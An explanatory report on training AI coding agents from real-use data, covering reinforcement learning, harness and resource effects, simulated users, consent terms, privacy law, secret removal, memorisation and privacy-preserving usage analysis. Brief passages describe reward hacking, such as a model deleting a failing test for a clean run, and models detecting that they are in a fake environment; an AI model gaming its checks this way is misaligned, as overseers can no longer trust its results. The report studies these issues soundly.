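# Training AI agents on real use: production traces, replayed services, cloned systems and online learning

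## Why agents meet different conditions in training and in use

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as file edits, shell commands or web services, and reading the results. Software engineers use agents to fix bugs, and companies use them to answer customers or operate websites. Developers train models for this work largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, a test or a judge scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The attempts usually happen in a simulated setting, on machines the developer controls. In use, the agent works on someone else's computer, with live services, for a person whose request may be one line long.

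Roboticists train controllers in simulators before running them on hardware, and they call the loss of performance on hardware the sim-to-real gap. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to language-model agents. It defines the gap as an agent's score in simulation minus its score on the same measure in real use, and traces it to differences in what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the world responds, and what earns a reward. The paper is a research agenda and reports few measurements of its own. A product team would more likely divide the same gap among the machine, the software around the model, the outside services, the tasks, and the person giving instructions.

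### How reinforcement learning trains an agent

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, trained its own coding model, Composer 2. Training starts with a prompt and an environment, meaning the machine, files, services and task in which the agent acts, together with a way to reset them. For Composer 2, the environment is a codebase inside an isolated container. The model acts on the codebase only through the harness, which consists of the system prompt, the tools, the code that decides what stays in the model's limited context, and the loop that runs it all. The model chooses an action, the harness executes its tool calls and returns the results, and the cycle repeats until the agent stops. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

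A verifier then scores how good the rollout was, and the training algorithm uses that score as the reward. The verifier can be a test suite, a written rubric, another model or a person. Cursor rewards correct, succinct code that follows good engineering practice, and penalizes habits that annoy users, such as making a to-do list without finishing it. No verifier captures everything its designers wanted. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high reward without doing what the designers meant to reward, for example by deleting a failing test to get a clean test run.

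Cursor samples a fixed number of rollouts per prompt, and the algorithm makes each rollout's actions more or less likely according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If four rollouts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the actions in the first two get a weight of +0.5 and those in the other two get −0.5. Some similar algorithms also divide by the group's standard deviation, but Cursor omits this step because it can exaggerate tiny differences. If the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, dividing gives the last rollout a weight of −1.73, compared with −1 for each failure in the first group, even though all four rollouts did nearly the same thing.

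Each update changes the model slightly, and a saved version of its weights is called a checkpoint. On-policy data come from the same version of the model that is being updated. Rollouts from an older version are less reliable for training, because their scores apply to choices that the current model might no longer make. Cursor's rollouts are long enough for this to matter within a single attempt, so its system can swap in newer weights while a rollout is under way. Stored sessions from real users have the same problem over a longer period, because the model that produced them may be months old.

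### Where the two settings differ

Limits on memory and processor time can change how often an agent succeeds. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource settings with the same model, harness and tasks. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting. Up to about three times the benchmark's recommended resources, the increase mostly stopped containers from crashing, and scores moved within noise. Beyond that, approaches that could not have worked before began to work. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of Python libraries, which exhausts a small machine's resources before they write any of the solution, while others use the standard library, which needs fewer resources.

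That experiment concerned testing, but the same thing should happen in training. Rollouts on powerful machines reward resource-heavy methods, which then fail on a modest laptop. The size of the effect depends on the task. On SWE-bench, a set of issues from open-source projects, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Cursor gives every training environment its own virtual machine with room for a full development setup. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, one of its researchers says that closely imitating real conditions matters because the model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment.

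Changing the harness can affect scores as much as changing the machine. Kimi K2.5, the open model from which Cursor built Composer 2, scored 65.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's harness, while its developer reported 73.0%. GLM-5 did better in Cursor's harness, scoring 59.6% on Terminal-Bench compared with the 56.2% its developer reported. Prompts and machines presumably differed too, so these gaps are only rough estimates of the harness's effect.

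Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on simple web tasks, then reversed the order of the fields in the text it reads at each step. The contents, available actions and rewards stayed the same, so the best decision at every step did too. Yet the model changed its preferred action in about half of the situations, and its success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. The paper expresses an agent's return (its accumulated reward, less a penalty for straying from a reference model) as a ceiling minus a mismatch. The ceiling is the best return any model could reach under that harness, and the mismatch is what this particular model loses by its own choices. Reversing the fields left the ceiling at 0.438 but raised the mismatch from 0.015 to 0.484, so the return fell from 0.423 to −0.046.

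Training under a fixed harness can only reduce the mismatch, while changing the harness can also raise the best performance an agent can reach. When Mu and colleagues added a command that performs two clicks at once, the trained model got worse at first. After further training under the new harness, it beat a copy that had received the same amount of extra training under the old one. A team that judges a new harness by how an old model performs in it can therefore reject a harness that would work better after training. The initial drop may differ in size between their two-billion-parameter model and large coding models, though their smaller test on coding harnesses is consistent with the same explanation.

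Developers also keep changing a product's harness after training ends. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), a report on an agent for live-streaming avatars, notes that a model that has memorised one version of the harness becomes outdated as soon as the product improves. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on a model from Xiaomi, describes training across many small harnesses, because a model trained in only one may learn methods that depend on that harness's details. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), most academic methods still train agents in one runtime and deploy them in another.

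Outside services fail in ways that clean training tools don't. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, injects six such failures: a timeout, a rate limit, expired credentials, a server error, a garbled reply, and a reply whose fields have changed. An agent trained only on successful calls gets no practice in retrying or giving up. However, adding failures to training can also impair learning. In an experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), random tool calls returned an error during training. A three-billion-parameter model coped with failure rates up to about 5%, but at 10% it learned more slowly and its final success rate dropped significantly. The researchers tested the finished models on tools that never failed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the practice helps when tools do fail.

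Developers' requests look little like benchmark problems. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding-agent sessions, with 1,229 problem statements from two versions of SWE-bench. In the real requests, 88% contained little beyond a bare problem statement, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. The researchers then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real pattern while keeping the underlying bug or feature, and the average success rate of seven models fell by 6.4 percentage points. What a request leaves out seems to matter more than its tone. Stating the desired behaviour raised success on bug fixes by 8 points, whereas reproduction steps made no measurable difference and casual wording had small effects that varied by model.

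Real jobs are also larger, and their descriptions are shorter. Cursor built an internal benchmark from its own engineers' sessions, in which the median description is 390 characters long and the median reference solution changes 181 lines. The public benchmarks used for comparison have descriptions of 1,185 to 3,055 characters and solutions of 7 to 10 lines. In one of Cursor's tasks, the engineer complains that a job reports failure although its second and third attempts succeeded, and points to a file and the logs. The logs contain unrelated warnings, and the cause is a bug in a build tool that carries an old error over between retries. Customers' requests may differ from those of Cursor's engineers, who are expert users of their own product, and many customers do not write in English. Liu and colleagues cite figures in which GPT-5's error rate on tool calls rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when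 the request switched from English to Chinese. Models often chose the right tool but copied Chinese words into fields that require English.

Cursor considers the user the hardest part of real use to reproduce. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Models can play the user, but they introduce modelling error, which the post gives as a reason to learn from live users, as Cursor does. The post includes no measurements to support the comparison.

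Simulated customers can be easier for an agent to serve than people are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. People sent short messages (29.0% of turns, against 1.0% for GPT-4o), gave details piecemeal and lost patience, while the simulators' messages were wordy, polite and complete from the start. The results of the benchmark's automatic check also often differed from the judgments of the human customers, who rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that received no reward. The people were crowd workers acting out a script, so real customers may behave differently. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026)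 found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

This weakness also affects training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained small chat assistants by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user, and asked 283 people to compare the results. The assistant trained against a model instructed to role-play a user won 51% of comparisons with its starting point, which is no better than chance. The one trained against a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%. On a separate benchmark, the two assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding, perhaps because those questions have right answers. Zhou and colleagues also warn that their findings may not extend to coding. For coding agents, Cursor's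 ranking is plausible but rests more on the company's experience than on published measurement.

A recording of a real person does not solve the problem by itself. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) explains that the user's recorded reply may no longer fit once a new agent takes a different path.

### An invented example: the payment retry

In this invented session, an engineer at an online shop types "payment retry keeps failing, pls fix". The agent searches the codebase and queries the payments service about one failed charge. The response shows that the service received three requests with the same key, a label it uses to recognise repeats, and returned its first refusal each time without trying the card again. The agent treats this as a timing problem and changes the delay between retries. The engineer replies, "no, the delay is fine, it's the key, look at the charge client". The agent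 undoes its edit, changes the charge client so that a retry after a refusal carries a new key, and runs the tests. The engineer renames one variable by hand and commits the result.

Real sessions go wrong in the same way. In one session from *SWE-chat*, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's corrections. If the company that makes the agent stores a record of the session, including the messages, tool calls, results and what the user did next, that record is a production trace.

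The methods for bringing training closer to use draw on different parts of that trace and differ in the access, engineering and risk they involve. Usage statistics need only a label such as "bug fix, payments, one correction", which takes little access or engineering and carries a small risk that a rare label identifies a customer. Reading the correction as a sign of failure requires the text of the session, and the reading can be wrong, since engineers also commit code they dislike. To turn the session into a training task, a team takes the request, the codebase as it stood beforehand and the committed fix. The team needs access to private source code, has to make that code run again, and risks leaking it through the trained model. Training inside the product's own harness uses the same tools and message formats but none of the engineer's data, and the team must run a copy of the product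 at training scale and keep it current. Record and replay stores the payments service's real responses and returns them when an agent makes a matching request. It is fairly cheap, but the recording may hold payment data, and it contains no response for an agent that tries the fresh key for the first time. A digital twin, a working imitation of the service that keeps state and responds to new requests, could handle that call, but somebody has to build it, and agents will learn its mistakes. A staging clone is a separate running copy of the shop's real software, usually with masked or invented data, so it needs the shop's cooperation and costs more to run. Online reinforcement learning repeatedly updates a model from the behaviour of live users with its latest deployed version, so the engineer's annoyed reply itself becomes a reward. It requires constant access to sessions and fast deployment,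 and it exposes customers to any reward hacking, which is one reason to compare versions in an A/B test, a randomised comparison on live users. Reinforcement fine-tuning trains an existing model further on one organisation's tasks and graders. The shop could use the whole session and keep it on its own systems, but it would have to write the graders itself, and a model tuned on a few hundred such sessions may learn the shop's quirks along with its needs.

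## Getting permission to use sessions and removing private data

Before the maker of a coding agent can learn from a session like the payment retry, it needs permission to use the session and must remove whatever it shouldn't train on. Both steps come first because a team can delete a file from a dataset in seconds, but removing it from a trained model is much harder.

### What a session contains

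The record of the payment retry holds more than the engineer's two messages. The agent opened source files, so the record contains the shop's private code. It also looked up a failed charge, so the record may include the name and email address of a customer who has never heard of the coding agent. If the agent read a configuration file, the record may also contain a database password. Error logs add internal server addresses, and file paths often include the engineer's name.

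TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount* indirectly suggests how common such material is. The security firm Claroc examined web apps that people had made with Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. About one app in ten contained sensitive or internal business information, and 2% held something serious. One app was a hospital directory with more than 3,500 names, and another had 18 accounts with unencrypted passwords in its code. Claroc looked at finished apps rather than stored sessions, but the agent presumably handled much of the same data while building them.

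### What the coding tools' terms allow

Most makers of coding tools treat personal plans and business plans differently. The table compares the terms in Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* and *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), which covers its coding assistant, Copilot.

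| Tool | Training on personal plans | Training on business plans | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Allowed if the user turns off a setting called Privacy Mode | Privacy Mode on by default; administrators can lock it | No fixed period: as long as necessary |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Depends on a setting that every user must choose | None under commercial terms | Personal plans: five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |
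| Copilot (GitHub) | On since 24 April 2026 unless the user opts out | None | No period in the announcement |

OpenAI and Google also treated personal and business users differently in their 2025 terms. OpenAI could train on personal use of ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex unless the user opted out, and Google could do the same with the individual version of Gemini Code Assist. Both excluded business customers' data by default.

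The settings have exceptions. Even when a user has refused training, Anthropic may use a conversation that its systems flag for safety review, including to train the models its safety team uses, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. Cursor makes a similar exception for flagged inputs. GitHub doesn't train on private repositories "at rest" (code in storage), but it may train on snippets that Copilot processes while someone works in one. Sessions excluded from training may still be stored. According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic by default stores organisations' transcripts of sessions on users' own machines for six years, unless the organisation sets its own limit or has a zero-retention arrangement.

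GitHub bases its case for collecting sessions on a smaller trial over the previous year, when it trained on data from Microsoft employees and saw what it calls meaningful improvements, including higher acceptance rates in several languages. It published no figures, and acceptance rates are an imperfect measure of quality because developers can keep a suggestion that is wrong. Anthropic argues that the data will improve coding and reasoning, and will help it catch abuse while flagging fewer harmless conversations. These claims are plausible because simulated users are poor substitutes for real ones, but both companies benefit from making them.

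Critics object mainly to how companies obtain permission. heise online's *Opt-out required* notes that Anthropic had previously stood out from competitors by not training on users' chats. Anthropic presents the new setting as a choice, which users had to make after 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. However, MPG ONE's *Does Anthropic Train on Your Data*, a vendor's blog post, quotes the terms as permitting training "unless you opt out of training". *Anthropic Privacy Update*, a news article, relays TechCrunch's concern that the pop-up's design nudged people towards sharing. It is also easy to pick the wrong setting. In *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*, Martisiute (2026) explains that new Cursor users choose a setting when they create an account, and admits that she allowed training by accident.

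By contrast, the code editor Zed stores a conversation only if the user rates a response. A company that adopted this rule would have much clearer permission to use sessions but far fewer of them, mostly from users who felt strongly about a response.

Terms also change after people agree to them. A footnote in Cursor's June 2026 terms exempted accounts created before 15 October 2025 from having their data shared with model providers. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a machine-written log of changes to companies' terms, lists the footnote's removal in July. However, ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* still mentions the exemption in September, so it is unclear whether it still applies. In August, *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cursor had switched on a new code-hosting service for paying users without publishing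 data terms for it.

A change in a company's ownership can matter as much to users as a change in its privacy policy. Cursor's policy lets it share personal data with affiliates, including any company that controls it, if they use the data consistently with the policy. On 14 August 2026, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had acquired it. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor's engineers noticed a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX's AI unit launched an assistant, Grok Bot, that month. An internal inquiry doesn't establish that any data was transferred, but users who accepted Cursor's terms in 2025 probably didn't expect that SpaceX could receive their data.

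A privacy setting may also cover less than users assume. In July 2026 a security researcher known as Cereblab analysed the network traffic of Grok Build's command-line version. The Russian technology site iXBT described the results in *Илон Маск пообещал удалить все данные пользователей после скандала с утечкой кода* (2026). With a 12-gigabyte test repository, the tool sent about 192 kilobytes in its request to the model but uploaded 5.1 gigabytes to xAI's cloud storage. The upload included the project's full edit history and an unmasked test key that Cereblab had planted. Switching off "Improve the model" didn't stop the upload, because that setting covered only consent to training. xAI then used its servers to disable the uploads, and Musk promised to delete what the company had collected. Cereblab had no evidence that xAI had misused the code. Playtech.ro's *Grok Build a încărcat codul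 complet al utilizatorilor în cloud* noted that no independent audit had confirmed the deletion.

### What data-protection law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any session that contains personal data, even if that is only the engineer's name in a file path. The tool's maker received the payment-retry session to fix a bug. To reuse it for training, the maker needs a legal basis, usually consent or "legitimate interests". Without consent for the new purpose, it must also be able to show that training is compatible with the original one. It has to tell people about the reuse and deal with objections and requests for deletion. It can take no more data than it needs, so an upload thousands of times larger than the task requires would be hard to defend.

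The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, set out a test for legitimate interests in its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. The developer must identify a specific, lawful interest, show that it can't reasonably pursue that interest without the personal data, and weigh the interest against the rights of the people concerned, considering whether they would expect this use. The Board also said that a trained model isn't automatically anonymous, and counts as anonymous only if the chance of someone getting a person's data out of it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

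The engineer can agree to training on her own messages, but she can't consent on behalf of the customer whose card the bank refused. The maker needs another legal basis to use that customer's details, or it has to remove them. When an employer provides the tool, the maker usually acts as a "processor", which may handle personal data only on the employer's instructions. Training its own models on that data would exceed those instructions and make the maker itself legally responsible for the data. This is partly why the tools' terms exclude business accounts from training. The rest is largely because companies want to protect their source code.

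### Removing private data

The first step is to drop sessions that the team has no permission to use. To do this reliably, the team must record each session's plan, the user's setting at the time, the version of the terms, and the owner of the code. The plan alone isn't enough because permission can also depend on who owns the code. GitHub excludes data from repositories owned by enterprises, and Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars the use of personal Copilot plans on university code unless the user has disabled training and obtained written approval.

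Next, a secret scanner searches the remaining sessions for passwords and access keys. Some services issue keys with a fixed prefix, which the scanner can match exactly. For other keys, it looks for strings too random to be ordinary words or code. It can easily miss a password in a chat message that reads like a normal phrase. It also has to search the repository's edit history, since deleting a password from the current version of a file leaves it in the older ones.

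Suppose a team has 1,000,000 sessions, 2% of them contain a secret, and a scanner catches 99% of those. The scanner then misses 200 of the 20,000 sessions with secrets. That assumes one secret per session. If each of the 20,000 sessions held three, and the scanner had an independent 99% chance of finding each secret, it would find all three in only 97.03% of those sessions, and about 594 would still leak at least one. If the scanner also wrongly flagged 1% of the 980,000 clean sessions, it would raise 9,800 false alarms, about a third of everything it flagged.

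The 99% is an estimate. A team can measure the rate by planting fake keys in sessions, much as Cereblab did, and counting how many remain after cleaning. If 10 out of 1,000 remain, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, or roughly 100 to 370 leaking sessions in the one-secret example. The test also covers only the kinds of secret that the team thought to plant.

Removing a key from the training copy of a session doesn't stop the key from working. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) describes a key that an xAI employee published on GitHub by mistake. GitGuardian, a scanning company, alerted the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April and gave access to at least 60 private models. A team that finds a working key in a session should therefore tell the key's owner, who can cancel it.

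Names, email addresses and account numbers need different treatment, because the agent often has to tell one customer from another. The usual method is to replace each with a pseudonym, a made-up value in the same format. Each value must get the same pseudonym everywhere it appears. In the payment retry, the clue to the bug was that three requests carried the same key. If the cleaning software replaced each occurrence with a different random value, the session would no longer make sense. A secret scanner might also delete the key, since it looks random. Under the GDPR, pseudonymised sessions remain personal data for anyone who holds the list linking the pseudonyms to real people.

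Paraphrasing removes more private data. A model can rewrite the engineer's messages, or invent a new session about a different shop with the same kind of bug. This hides details that no scanner looks for, such as an unreleased product that only one company could be working on. But the rewriting model tends to tidy up the text, so "Payment retry keeps failing, pls fix" may become a complete and polite bug report, without the vagueness that made the real request useful. An invented session also needs a working codebase and a bug that actually occurs. Anthropic states that it filters or obfuscates sensitive data with automated tools, but its 2025 announcement gives no error rate.

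To honour a deletion request that arrives after all this work, the team has to find the user's sessions and every paraphrase, training task and summary made from them. Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations in future training, but according to MPG ONE, switching off the training setting doesn't affect data in a released model or in a training run that has already started. Removing the data from a released model would mean retraining it without the session, or using "unlearning" methods, which try to suppress particular knowledge and are hard to verify.

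### How a model repeats its training text

A language model trained on text learns to predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. It can learn to predict ordinary code from general patterns. A random password follows no pattern, so the model can learn to predict it only by memorizing the password. The model may then write it out when given the text that preceded it in training.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, selected 1,800 outputs that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 were verbatim copies of training data. Some included names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some appeared in only one training document. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found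 that models memorise more as they get larger, as a passage appears more often in the training data, and as the prompt includes more of the original context. Repetition is a particular danger with sessions because an agent may open the same configuration file every morning, so one missed password could appear in hundreds of sessions. Removing duplicates lowers the risk even when the scanner misses a password.

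Unlike ordinary training, reinforcement learning usually changes only the probabilities of text the agent wrote, not of the files and tool results it read. This should reduce memorisation, but if the agent copies a password into a command and the attempt earns a high reward, training makes that command more likely. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Alignment Data in Open Models*, found that open models readily reproduce data from the later stages of their training, including reinforcement learning. They compared texts by meaning, and estimated that comparing them character by character would have undercounted the extracted data by a factor of at least ten. A search for exact copies can therefore miss private data that a model has memorised.

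A team can test whether its model memorizes secrets with the method from *The Secret Sharer* (2019), by Carlini, Liu and colleagues. The team inserts a made-up secret, such as "the access code is 281734", into the training data, then ranks all one million possible six-digit codes by how likely the trained model is to produce them. The secret's exposure is log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(its rank). A code that the model never learned should rank near the middle, around 500,000, for an exposure of about 1. If the inserted code ranks first, its exposure is about 19.9, the maximum, and an attacker who starts with the most likely code would find it on the first try.

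Differentially private training limits memorisation with a mathematical guarantee. A training method M is (ε, δ)-private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible resulting models, Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ. When ε and δ are small, nobody can learn much from the finished model about whether any one record was in the data. The developer caps how much each example can change the model and adds random noise to every update.

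The noise also obscures useful information. In 2025 Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, with ε of at most 2, and judged it about as capable as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Its guarantee covers single sequences of 1,024 tokens, while one agent session can be many times longer. Protecting ten sequences from the same user would raise ε to 20, and a bound of e^20, about 485 million, offers almost no protection. A team that starts from an existing model and adds noise only while training on sessions should lose less performance, but it would still have to protect whole users rather than short passages. For most teams, careful cleaning followed by planted-secret tests is more realistic.

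### Whose sessions are missing

Rules that protect companies also keep their work out of the training data. Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* advises business administrators to first enforce Privacy Mode across the whole organisation. The remaining sessions come mostly from people on personal plans who left training on, so the data will tend to contain too many side projects and small codebases and too few of the large private systems that employees maintain.

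Excluding some users' data can greatly change a measured success rate. Suppose an agent does 70% of its work in companies that exclude their data, where it succeeds half the time, and 30% on personal plans, where it succeeds 80% of the time. Its true success rate is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 80% = 59%, but a team that sees only personal sessions would measure 80%. The team could correct for an under-represented group by giving its sessions more weight, but not for a group with no sessions. If the team trained on the personal sessions, most of the training would also go to problems that business customers may not have.

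The developer's own staff can fill some of the gap. GitHub already trains on data from Microsoft employees and plans to add data from its own employees, and Cursor built its internal benchmark from its engineers' work. These people work in large private codebases, but they aren't typical customers, so their sessions would still miss systems such as a hospital's billing software or a bank's decades-old code. The developer could ask such customers for counts of each type of task instead of the sessions, or train a separate model inside a customer's own environment so that the data never leaves the company.

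## Learning what users do without reading their sessions

A team needs to know early how common each type of task is, because that shows which environments to build. If 30% of sessions are bug fixes in web applications and almost none involve mobile apps, the team can start with web bug fixes. These counts are much less sensitive than the sessions behind them, but staff who read even a sample of sessions to estimate them would see private material, and they couldn't read millions of sessions. Several companies now have a language model read the sessions and show staff only summaries of large groups.

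### How Clio turns conversations into counts

Anthropic has documented its system, Clio, in the most detail (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Clio takes a random sample of conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, and extracts several attributes, or "facets", from each. Ordinary code counts some of these, such as the number of turns. A small model describes others, such as what the user asked for, in at most two sentences. It is instructed to leave out personal details and all proper nouns. For the payment retry, it might write that the user wanted help with a payment feature that fails when it repeats a charge.

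Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the summaries into k groups. It places k centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The team chooses k, which can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps its values secret because abusers could use them to work out how much activity would escape notice.

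Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining group, a larger model receives 50 summaries from inside the group and 50 from just outside it, and writes a short title and a two-sentence description that set the group apart. A model then rates the privacy of each description from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that contain private information. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a broad category and move down to specific ones. Web and mobile development made up more than 10% of a million conversations from October 2024.

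Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, assuming an average length of 1,000 tokens. Coding-agent sessions are often far longer. At the same prices, processing 100,000 sessions of 100,000 tokens each would cost about $2,500, still far less than training a large model.

### How accurate and private the results are

Human reviewers judged 96% of 200 Clio summaries accurate. They also found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical group didn't clearly belong there. To test the whole system, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%.

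These figures may be too optimistic for coding agents. The real conversations came from Claude's chat website, and Claude wrote the artificial ones from a tidy list of topics. Most of the summary errors occurred in long conversations on several subjects, where the model left out some of the user's requests. An engineer may fix a bug, reorganise a module and update a server in one session with an agent, so Clio could easily miss part of the work.

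An automated auditor checked 5,000 conversations at each stage for information that could identify a person or a specific group. It found such information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the first summaries, and none of the group descriptions. On 1,237 test examples with known answers, the auditor was right 98% of the time. However, Claude models both wrote and checked the summaries, so the auditor could miss the same identifying details as the summariser. When Anthropic investigates abuse, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and a few authorised staff can then trace results to individual accounts.

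Anthropic now calls Clio Anthropic Insights, and in August 2026 it announced a pilot that lets outside researchers use it. Third-party auditors of the system could not identify any users. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an outsider could extract private medical details from artificial chats in a local copy of Clio, despite its layers of protection. They argue that the audit didn't consider people who might target a particular study now that outsiders can run one. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and told them it was exploring stronger filters and tighter access.

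### What a mathematical guarantee costs

Clio's privacy depends on models following their instructions. Differential privacy avoids that dependence by guaranteeing that the published summaries would hardly change if any one conversation were left out. As before, a smaller ε means more privacy.

Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a simplified version of Clio. It adds random noise when it places the group centres and again when it counts the conversations in each group, then skips groups whose noisy count is too low. Noise that shifts a count by one or two hardly matters in a group of 1,000, but it hides whether a particular person was in a group of three. For a sample of conversations in each group, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword totals, and a model writes the group's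 description from the top keywords alone. Because that model is never given the conversations, it cannot repeat a customer's name from one. Google has since used Urania to study requests for image generation and editing (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, 2026).

The noise removes much of the detail a training team would want. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with their simplified, non-private Clio on a public set of chatbot conversations. At its weakest privacy setting, Urania covered 72% of the topics the non-private version found. At the strictest, it covered 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. In one conversation, a user asked how to get the last character of a file in Bash, a command-line language, and convert it to hexadecimal. The non-private version filed this under scripting and command-line automation, while Urania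 filed it under "Software Development, Version Control, and Educational Resources". A team could use the non-private label to design a command-line environment, but Urania's label is too broad to help much in deciding what to build.

Even the strictest setting gives a fairly weak guarantee. The ε values of its steps add up to about 5, which allows a result to be up to 148 times as likely with a given conversation as without it. At the weakest setting, the total is about 17 and the limit is about 24 million times. These are worst-case bounds, and real leakage is probably much smaller. The guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so it protects frequent users less.

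*SHIP* (2026), which presents a later differentially private method, reports that most existing private methods also count each attribute separately. This makes planning harder, because if half of all sessions are bug fixes and half involve Java, the share of Java bug fixes could be anything from zero to 50%. Clio's approach is more useful for a developer that already holds the sessions and only wants to plan its training. Differential privacy makes more sense when counts leave the organisation that holds the data, for example when a bank reports its usage to the developer.

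### Finding where coding agents frustrate people

Usage counts show what people attempt, but a team also needs to know where the agent fails them. Factory's *Signals* (2026) describes a daily analysis in which a model looks for signs of frustration in sessions of at least 30 steps with Droid, the company's coding agent. The model looks for users who restate a request three or more times in a row, reject the agent's tool calls, undo its work or write words such as "broken". It records each incident in general terms, without quoting the user or the code. The system also groups the incidents to find new categories, such as "context churn", in which users repeatedly add a file to the material the agent works with and then remove it.

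Factory uses the results mainly to fix its product. It reported that repeated rephrasing by users fell by 30% within 48 hours of a change to how Droid handles ambiguous requests. The same results could guide training. For example, tool timeouts caused more than half of the most serious incidents, so it would make sense to build training environments where tools sometimes time out.

All of this comes from Factory itself, which doesn't report how often the model's labels are right. Its sample daily report lists friction in 34 of 1,946 sessions, which is 1.7%, but gives the rate as 27%. A chart of a few random sessions on the same page shows 58%. The report may only be an illustration, but a team would need to know which figure was right before it built anything. Factory also excludes sessions with fewer than 30 steps, so users who give up quickly don't appear.

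### From usage shares to a training mix

Suppose a team has the following figures for an invented coding agent. Migrations here means moving a codebase to a new framework or database.

| Type of task | Share of sessions | Agent replies per session | Share of replies | Success rate | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edits | 50% | 2 | 10% | 95% | 11% |
| Bug fixes | 30% | 10 | 30% | 70% | 39% |
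| New features | 15% | 20 | 30% | 50% | 33% |
| Migrations | 5% | 60 | 30% | 20% | 17% |

A set of 10,000 training tasks that matches the session shares would contain 5,000 small edits, 3,000 bug fixes, 1,500 new features and 500 migrations. These shares depend on the unit being counted. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled whole conversations, which counts each one equally, and sometimes sampled Claude's replies, which gives long conversations more weight. In this example, migrations make up 5% of sessions but 30% of replies.

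Copying the session shares also wastes training on tasks that the agent already does well. Under an algorithm like Cursor's, the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all earn the same reward. With four rollouts, a pass-or-fail reward and a 95% success rate, all four succeed 81% of the time. By the same calculation, only about 4,800 of the 10,000 tasks would produce both successes and failures. If the team matched each task type's share of failures instead, it would train on about 1,090 small edits, 3,910 bug fixes, 3,260 new features and 1,740 migrations, and about 7,000 tasks would produce both. These totals assume that tasks of the same type are equally hard. In practice, the current model always solves some tasks and never solves others, so both totals would be lower.

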